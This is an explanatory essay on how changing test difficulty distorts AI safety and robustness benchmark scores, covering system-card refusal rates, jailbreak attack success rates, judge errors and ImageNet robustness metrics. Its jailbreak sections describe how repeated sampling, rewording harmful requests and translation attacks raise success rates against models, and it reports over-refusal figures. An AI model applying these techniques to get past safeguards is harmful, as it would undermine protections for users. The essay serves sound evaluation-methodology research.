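# Measuring progress on AI safety and robustness benchmarks when the tests change in difficulty

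## Why a safety score changes when the test changes

A safety benchmark is a standard test of whether an AI system behaves acceptably. Some safety benchmarks give a chatbot harmful requests and count how often it helps. Others give it harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count how often it refuses. A robustness benchmark measures whether a system keeps working under bad conditions, such as when a photograph is noisy or a user tries to trick the model. Each question, prompt or task in a benchmark is an item, and the set of items used to compute a score is the evaluation set. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks each response as a pass or a fail. The score is usually the share of passes.

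Anthropic publishes scores of this kind with each Claude model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a set of harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The "harmless response rate" is the share of these prompts to which the model's response did not facilitate the requested harm. Opus 5 scored 96.34%. The over-refusal rate is the share of a companion set of benign prompts that the model refused, so lower is better. Opus 5 refused 0.09%.

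An average of this sort depends on the items as much as on the model. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring a model from measuring it. They arrange results in a table with one row per model and one column per item. A model's score is the mean of its row, but a low mean can come from a weak model or from hard items, and the mean alone doesn't show which. An item's difficulty is how good a model must be to pass it.

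### Why evaluation sets do not last

One reason to replace a test is saturation, when most systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Twenty-nine of the 60 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

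That count depends on a technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to keep very large tests from dominating. For a test of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, this gives an index of about 0.70, while using the full count gives practically zero. When they switched to the full count, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band. The study also found no sign that secret test items delay saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret items.

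Safety tests saturate as well. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic described its single-prompt tests as nearly saturated. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both gave harmless responses to more than 99.6% of the harmful prompts. The company kept the old set of 6,000 handwritten prompts, which still helps detect when a new model does worse than earlier ones, and built a harder, experimental set of 140,000 generated prompts. In the new set, the harmful requests are less explicit, and the harmless ones come with elaborate justifications or academic framing.

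Once a test is public, its questions and answers can also leak into the training data of later models, which may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, retested AI agents on 690 simulated office tasks that had been on the open web since 2024. They could not reliably separate real gains from memorisation, and advise readers to treat the measured improvement over time as an upper bound on the real gain. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle both images and text, gives the same advice about public test sets in general. The usual fix is to replace leaked items with new ones, which changes the test again.

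Test-makers also add new attacks as they appear, because a model that resists every older attack may fail against a new one. They widen the subject matter too. Before testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic added prompts in Hindi and a category on high-yield explosives, which changed the scores of its older models.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has only two kinds of item, easy and hard. Model A passes 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. Its successor, model B, passes 95% and 55%, so B is better on both. In the first year, 80% of the items are easy. By the second year, the test-makers have replaced most of the items, and only 20% are easy.

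In the first year the developer publishes A's score:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 + 8 = 80

In the second year it publishes B's score:

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 55 = 19 + 44 = 63

The published figures fall by 17 points although the model has improved in every respect. To see why, one needs a number that nobody published, A's score on the second test:

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 18 + 32 = 50

The same model scores 80 on the first test and 50 on the second, so the 30-point drop is entirely due to the second test being harder. On that second test, the newer model scores 63, which is a 13-point improvement over the older model. Together, the drop and the improvement account for the 17-point fall from 80 to 63.

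B would have scored 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87 on the first test, 7 points more than A, so reporting a 13-point lead would overstate the difference.

| | First-year test (80% easy) | Second-year test (20% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 |
| Model B | 87 | 63 |
| Gain from A to B | 7 | 13 |

Neither figure is the true gain. B leads by 5 points on easy items and by 15 on hard ones, so its lead on a test that mixes them falls somewhere in between, depending on the mix. Even a corrected gain applies only to a particular mix of items, and anyone who reports one has to state the mix.

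Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and write Δ(z) for one model's lead over another on items of difficulty z. The lead on a whole test is the average of Δ(z) over its items. Changing the mix of items can change that lead by at most L × W. L is the steepest rate at which Δ changes along the scale. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the share of items that must move to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by how far they move. If the easy items in the example sit at 0 and the hard ones at 1, and the lead rises evenly between them, L is 10 points and W is 0.6, because 60% of the items move the full length of the scale. The limit is then 6 points, exactly the difference between the gains of 13 and 7.

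If one model leads another by more than L × W on the mix of difficulty that matters, it will also lead on the test. When no one has specified which mix matters, Sun and colleagues propose weighting every level of difficulty equally as a neutral default. They examined 25 benchmarks, none of them safety tests, and found that 10 departed from that default by an average of at least a tenth of the scale.

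In the example, no mix can put A ahead because B is better on every item type. With real models, a new test can be harder for one model but not another, and their ranking can reverse, as it did on Anthropic's two sets of harmless prompts. On the old set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 0.09% of prompts and Opus 4.6 refused 0.68%. On the harder set, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. Some of the change comes from coverage, because the harder set is in English only and leaves out explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was more cautious. Language does not explain the reversal, because Sonnet 4.5 also refused less often on the English part of the old set (0.04% against 0.37%). Anthropic's explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a long justification as a possible pretext, while Opus 4.6 responds to the underlying question.

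The new set of harmful prompts, which was meant to be harder, was barely harder than the old one. No model's harmless response rate differed by more than 0.4 percentage points between the new set and the English part of the old set. Anthropic could only discover this because it ran its older models on the new prompts.

### Running the old system on the new test

The simplest remedy is to run the old system again on the new test, which supplies the missing score of 50 in the worked example. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that anyone who revises a benchmark run the same systems on both versions, using matched tasks where possible.

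GPT-4, the best agent of 2024, completed 43% of the tasks in the original WorkBench study. For the 2026 edition, Styles and Miller repaired faulty answer keys and misleading instructions, then ran GPT-4 on both versions in the same way. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, so the repairs alone raised its score by eight points. The best agent of 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7%. That is a gain of nearly 55 points over the published 43%, but only about 41 over GPT-4's score on the corrected version. Comparing against the published score overstates the newer model's gain, partly because the revision made the test easier.

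They did not apply this correction to their main safety figure. They report that harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 to 1.9% for Fable 5. The 26% comes from the original test and an older method of connecting the model to its tools. On the 2026 version, GPT-4-turbo caused side effects in 22.3% of tasks, so the changes in testing probably explain only a small part of the fall.

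The rerun is often impossible. Companies retire old models, and outsiders can't test a hosted model once it is gone. Sometimes the old scoring method can't be used. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, could not apply one test's original method to GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, and the hosted services do not release them.

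Private test prompts are a further obstacle, since only the organisation that holds them can run them. Anthropic carried out most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. It tested several recent models alongside Opus 5 and notes that their results differ from those in earlier system cards "due to routine evaluation updates". Opus 4.6 had a harmless response rate of 99.64% in February and Opus 5 had 96.34% in July. The tables reporting these two rates have no model in common, so a reader with only those tables cannot tell how much of the three-point drop is due to the models.

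Test-makers can prepare for this by including some of the old test's items, unchanged, in the new one. These are called anchor items. If the results for each item are saved, anyone can compare A and B on the anchor items even after A is no longer available. But anchor items are also the oldest in the test, so they are the most likely to have leaked.

### Changes that are not difficulty

A change in grading criteria can change a score even when every test item stays the same. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents whose maintainers offer a command for re-grading old runs under new rules. One release altered the pass criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Re-grading 800 stored runs from four older models under the new criteria flipped 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores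 changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

Graders also differ in which answers they count. In some of the cybersecurity results that *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* covers, the original program graded only the answers it could parse, which covered a small fraction of the questions attempted. A model could get a high score from the few answers in the right format. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists updated graders, better prompts and better tools among the reasons a later model may look better than it is.

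The number of attempts matters most in tests of attacks. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success rises to 40% with ten attempts and above 99% with a hundred, even though the model and the test items are the same. The testing firm Gray Swan allowed its automated attacker 150 attempts per task against Opus 5, so comparing its result with one from a single attempt would tell us little. Comparing attack success rates (the share of attempted attacks or attacked requests that end in a harmful response) therefore requires a stated number of attempts for each.

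When attackers adapt to a model, their effort becomes harder to separate from the test's difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that evaluators often adjust the questions to suit the model under attack. Two models then face different tests, even when the tests share a name and are run in the same week.

### Five kinds of adjustment

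When a rerun is impossible, or when it covers too few systems, researchers restate the raw score relative to something else. The result is a normalised score, and there are five main ways to produce one:

- A ratio to a baseline divides a system's result by that of a fixed older or simpler method on the same test, so that extra difficulty affects both halves of the fraction.
- Distance from a trend uses many systems to establish what score on a new test normally goes with a given score on the old one, and credits a system only with what it achieves beyond that.
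- A grade against a reference system states how much better or worse a system does than a named system on the same items.
- A measure of the attacker's effort records the hours, money or attempts that people needed to defeat a system's safeguards.
- Estimated item difficulty comes from a statistical model, usually from the family known as item response theory, which works out from a table of passes and fails how hard each item is and how able each system is, so that systems can share a scale without having answered the same items.

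## Attack success rates in jailbreak studies

All five adjustments start from a raw score, which in tests of attacks on language models is usually the attack success rate. Most studies that report this rate are about jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers cite the rate as evidence that one model is safer than another, or that a new jailbreak works better than older ones.

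In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often can't support such claims. Their paper combines a theoretical argument with reruns of experiments from two earlier jailbreak studies.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare a jailbreak study to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients in the trial survive for three years on a new drug, against 40% on the standard treatment. The claim that the drug is better is about patients in general, so these figures are estimates of survival rates in the wider population. If the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three in the other, nobody would accept the comparison, however large the trial.

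An attack success rate is, in the same sense, an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves its goal. That probability depends on which requests an attacker might make, the conditions of the attack (such as the number of attempts), and what counts as a success. A study replaces these with a list of requests, a test procedure and a judge (the usual name for the grader in jailbreak studies).

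The paper gives two conditions that together are enough to make two rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. It wouldn't make sense, for example, to compare a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. Measurement validity means that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to measure, so the requests must be harmful and the judge must apply the intended definition of success. Larger samples and narrower confidence intervals don't help meet either condition.

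### The number of attempts

An attack success rate usually counts requests rather than individual attempts, and a study may mark a request as a success if any one of many attempts worked. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established method called GCG. They collected 392 responses to each request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, but collected only one response per request with GCG.

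The effect of extra attempts follows from a short formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The table gives the result for other values.

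| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |

This leaves open which method is better, despite the figures of 89% and 31%. GCG produces 500 versions of each prompt on the way to its final one, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of them.

The formula applies to one request at a time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that applying it to an average over many requests generally gives the wrong answer. For example, two lists of 100 requests can both have an average success rate of 1% on a single attempt. If every request in the first list has a 1% chance, about 98 of them will have succeeded at least once after 392 attempts each. If one request in the second list always succeeds and the other 99 never do, only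 one will have succeeded after the same number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others had gone from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

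Because of these differences between requests, the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many attempts the testers make. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attack that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

They also offer a way to convert between attempt counts. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each request. The fit gives a number α, which is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. The success rate after a large number of attempts N then follows from the rate after a smaller number n:

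rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. When Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict results for 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. This conversion could let a reader compare a study that stopped at 100 attempts with one that ran 1,000, provided both used the same requests and judge and published the results for each request. A different list of requests would need a new fit.

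Most attacks also have settings, and researchers tend to publish the result for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack on the open model Mistral-7B under nine settings. The best setting succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, while the average over all nine was 39.7%. They propose reporting the gap as a fraction of the best result, which here is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425, and also the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded, which was 88%. Rerunning the best setting would probably have produced some of the rise from 69% to 88%, since every extra run is another attempt.

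### Repeated sampling as a simple baseline

If extra attempts alone raise the success rate, researchers need to know how much they would raise it without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request. They also sent their 160 requests unaltered, but only once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, 31% of these single responses counted as successes, while the best jailbreak reached 88%.

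Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests to the same model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak scored 57 points higher than a single attempt with unaltered requests, but only 5 points higher than repeated sampling. Repeated sampling also beat most of the other jailbreaks, which scored below 60% on this model. It is thus a simple baseline that a new jailbreak has to beat before its result counts as a gain.

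The lead of 5 points is approximate because the two studies used different judges. The repeated sampling also ran at a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues used. Output that random can become incoherent, and a judge may wrongly count fragments of text as help.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. By the strictest judge's count, none of the study's eight jailbreaks exceeded 30% on this model, though they were limited to 25 responses per request. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the study covers three small open models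 and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment, but even by the hand count, repeated sampling raised the success rate substantially on this model.

Both groups recommend that anyone testing a jailbreak also send the unaltered requests, with the same number of attempts and the same settings, and report both success rates.

### The requests and their wording

Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and concluded that many were harmless, so a success rate of 31% for unaltered requests on one of the safest models may not mean that the model is unsafe. One request in the adult-content category is for tips on using dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks for political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy forbade such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests in that category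 was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several are only questions about whether the model can do something, so a model can answer yes without doing it.

The requests were checked against the version of OpenAI's policy probably in force during the original study, because the company has changed the policy several times since. Such changes can make a fixed list of forbidden requests out of date.

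The same paper warns against comparing rates between categories of harm. Nobody has matched the categories for difficulty, so the test might be much easier for a model on adult content than on hate speech. Comparing categories does make sense if the requests come from real use of a deployed system, because the rates then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

Rewording a harmful request can make it much more likely to succeed, even when the intent stays the same. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, took harmful tasks from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, and rewrote them in ways that kept the intent. They tested 31 models from various developers. Three language models judged each response by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The success rate was 3.84% for the original tasks and 55.75% overall for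 the new benchmark (the paper also gives 55.14% for the rewritten tasks). The term for this kind of loss in AILuminate's own jailbreak test is "resilience gap".

The test is close to saturated with its original wording, but models' results differ widely on the rewritten tasks. Anthropic's models failed on 16.73% of the rewritten tasks, OpenAI's on about 42%, and several other developers' on more than 65%. Anyone who tracked only the results for the original wording from year to year would conclude that developers had almost solved the problem.

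Rewriting made the items more difficult without changing the harm they ask for, so two tests can cover the same dangers and still give very different scores. Some of the difference could come from the judges if they make more mistakes on responses to rewritten tasks, but those mistakes would have to be very common to explain a gap of about 50 points.

### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight jailbreaks with three judges. One judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, a group of translation-based attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases and ranked first. Another judge, a language model instructed to check whether the response was specific and convincing, scored the same attacks at 2.7% and ranked them last. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses selected for scoring only translated the request back into English, which neither refused the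 request nor helped with it.

In that case the two judges were applying different definitions of success. Judges that share a definition can still make different numbers of mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues work out the consequences. Let α now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the rate that a study can expect to report is:

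TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each system correctly. The expected measured success rates still differ, at 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, if the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first, but detects 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its errors.

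Researchers who have measured both error rates for each system can correct the bias by solving the equation for α. For the system that scored 46%, this gives the true rate, (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely check their judge separately for each model. They cite one study in which Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with attack success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a judge based on ChatGPT, with rates of 64% and 36%.

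Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues apply the attempts formula to a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. If its mistakes are independent, then over 50 attempts it will count about 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks even if the model never gives a harmful answer. This error could inflate the 83% from repeated sampling and the jailbreak results beside it. Checking a judge's accuracy on individual responses is therefore not enough if it will be used to pick the best of 50.

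### Whether trends across years are readable

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a more pessimistic view of the whole field. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Its standard problem used to be attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacker could change each pixel by a small, fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Researchers have worked on that problem for a decade without solving it.

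The paper argues that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker can type anything, so there is no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used in studies of image attacks. Automatic searches for the worst possible attack work poorly on text, and people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Without a precise account of what an attacker can do, developers have little basis for a defence with guarantees, and many simply train against the attacks they already know. Evaluation is harder because the judges are unreliable and companies change hosted models without announcing it.

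Some of the obstacles to measuring trends across years are practical, and researchers can reduce them. The weights of a downloaded open model don't change, and researchers who save every response can grade them all again when a better judge becomes available. They can also keep the requests, wording, number of attempts and attack settings the same from year to year. A falling success rate would then show that newer models resist those attacks better under those conditions. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend narrow, formally defined problems because researchers can measure progress on them. The image problem supports this recommendation, since its fixed pixel limit let researchers compare methods even while progress was slow.

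Fixing the test conditions does not limit what attackers can try. Testing a model on a set list of attacks gives only a minimum for how often it can be made to fail, and the result can improve because the developer trained on the list. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack in the average case, but they say worst-case security has "barely improved" because most models still produce harmful output under attack.

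That evidence shows that the problem remains unsolved, but not how fast robustness is changing. A model that can be jailbroken in ten minutes and one that takes experts weeks to jailbreak both count as broken. To detect an improvement from the first to the second, testers would have to fix the goal, let attackers use any method they like, and record how much effort each jailbreak takes.

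## Image classifiers: ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and effective robustness

Researchers working on image classifiers developed two of the five adjustments, dividing by a baseline and measuring distance from a trend, around 2019 and 2020. An image classifier is a program that identifies what a photograph shows. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs. A model learns from one part of the collection and then assigns each of 50,000 other photographs to one of 1,000 classes, such as a breed of dog or a type of fence. Its accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, and its error rate is the remainder.

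By 2018 the best models scored about 83% on ImageNet, but in practice classifiers also have to handle blurred, dark and unusual pictures. Researchers therefore built shifted tests, which use the same classes but different images, and found that models usually did worse on them. They then had to work out how much of each drop in accuracy came from the model and how much from the images.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

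*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by using a program to damage the ImageNet test photographs. It has 15 types of corruption, including several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the test is meant to show how well a classifier handles damage that was not in its training data.

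Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a well-known neural network from 2012, misclassified 56.5% of the photographs with altered brightness, averaged over the five severities, and 92.3% of those with impulse noise (scattered specks of wrong colour). To put the 15 types on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each type by AlexNet's errors on the same type:

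corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over five severities)

The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. As a percentage, AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and lower is better. On JPEG compression, AlexNet's average error rate was 60.7%, while that of ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, was about 46.7%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 77. Its mCE was 76.7.

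The division also changes how much each corruption counts. One extra point of error adds about 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness (1 / 0.565) but only 1.1 for impulse noise (1 / 0.923). Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. Any baseline does give a usable scale, but each one weights the corruptions differently, so the ranking of two models with different strengths could depend on which baseline is used.

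A model can have a low mCE simply because it is a better classifier overall. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged photographs, its clean error, before dividing. (The printed formula is ambiguous about how often to subtract it, but the published results fit only if one subtracts it at every severity.) JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7%, or 17.2 points, and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 46.7%, or 22.8 points. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the compressed photographs, but its relative corruption error was 132 because its error rose more.

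| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

All the later networks in the table are more robust than AlexNet by mCE, but the VGG and ResNet networks are less robust by relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from higher accuracy. The DenseNet and ResNeXt networks improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 is the clearest case, because it was slightly worse than ResNet-50 on undamaged photographs but better on damaged ones.

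The relative measure is also biased, because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. The published figures are enough to calculate each network's average accuracy on the damaged photographs and to compare AlexNet with ResNet-50 in a third way.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undamaged photographs | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Average accuracy on damaged photographs | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Points lost | 35.4 | 37.1 |
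| Share of accuracy kept | 37% | 51% |

ResNet-50 lost slightly more points than AlexNet but kept a much larger share of its accuracy, so which network counts as more robust depends on whether we compare the points lost or the share kept. The data don't show which comparison is better. We would also need an estimate of how far accuracy would be expected to fall for a model with ResNet-50's clean accuracy.

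The baseline can also vary between studies. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups had used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and takes its AlexNet error rates from another group's paper. Two mean corruption errors are comparable only if both studies prepared the images the same way and divided by the same AlexNet results.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet-C adds artificial damage to existing photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new, undamaged photographs. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test for almost ten years, so the scores might have reflected luck and adaptation to those particular images. To check, the team built a new test by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

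The ImageNetV2 team gathered photographs from Flickr, an image-sharing site also used for the original test, and kept to pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures of a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the original test, so the team could estimate the spread of selection frequencies in each original class. They then drew ten new pictures per class with a matching spread, for a total of 10,000.

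The team did the same for CIFAR-10, a test with very small pictures in ten classes. The new version has 2,000 pictures, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original.

Every model did worse on the new tests. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in which pictures were chosen could explain only a point or two of the drop, so either the models had adapted to the old tests (overfitting) or the new pictures were harder.

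If overfitting were the cause, progress on the old test should have brought less and less progress on the new one, because the latest models were the product of the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. These lines summarise the results, with accuracies in percent:

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test to about 1.7 on its new version. The models also kept almost the same ranking. Recht and colleagues inferred that the gains of the previous decade were real and that the new pictures were slightly harder. They acknowledge one gap in the argument, because overfitting could have lowered every model's new score by about the same number of points without reducing either ratio.

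They also suggest how a line like this could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. This is close to the idea behind item response theory. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 97.7%. If a new test has a higher average difficulty and the same spread, every model moves down by the same distance on this scale. In percentage points, however, the strong models lose less, because they are close to 100%, where the scale is compressed.

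Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and not as the true explanation, but their CIFAR-10 results fit it well. The best model fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much weaker one, which used a method older than modern neural networks, fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. On the scale inside Φ, the best model fell from 2.14 to 1.70 and the weaker one from 1.06 to 0.62, a loss of about 0.45 for both. A test that is harder by the same amount for every model would produce much the same slope, so a slope of 1.7 doesn't show that better models cope better with new pictures. On ImageNet, the same conversion gives a loss of 0.36 for the best model and 0.31 for AlexNet, so the better model lost slightly more.

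### Why the new pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues made two other versions of the test by choosing pictures from the same pool in different ways. All three versions contain only correctly labelled pictures, yet average accuracy is almost 14 percentage points lower on the hardest than on the easiest.

| How the team chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
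|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The range is about as wide as the range across all the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and its closest equivalents. Convolutional networks were the standard design for image models at the time. A detail of how people select the pictures can therefore change a score by as much as several years of research did.

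The original pictures in the table had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the matched set's 0.73, so the matched set should have been no harder, yet classifiers scored lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed this to the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, a measured selection frequency depends partly on chance. ImageNet's creators had already discarded pictures that few people recognised, while the new Flickr pool still contained many of them. A Flickr picture that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an original picture with the same score to have scored too high by chance.

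They compare this to matching two piles of coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

To check, Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to new workers, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so people found the new pictures harder to recognise in these grids. They also reran the matching on the earlier team's data with five workers per picture instead of ten. The noisier measurements made the replica harder, as the theory predicts, and the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

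They then estimated what the accuracy loss would have been if the two sets had matched. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new measurements cut the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for this with the jackknife, a standard statistical method, reduced the estimate to 4.6 points. A more detailed model of the noise gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The last two estimates depend on assumptions about how the noise is distributed, but the simple reweighting alone removes about half the loss.

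An experiment with people seems to suggest the opposite. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people extensively on the 1,000 classes, then had them label 1,000 pictures from each test. About a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one valid label, so any correct label counted. Each person's accuracy on the two tests differed by less than one percentage point. Under the same scoring, the models' accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

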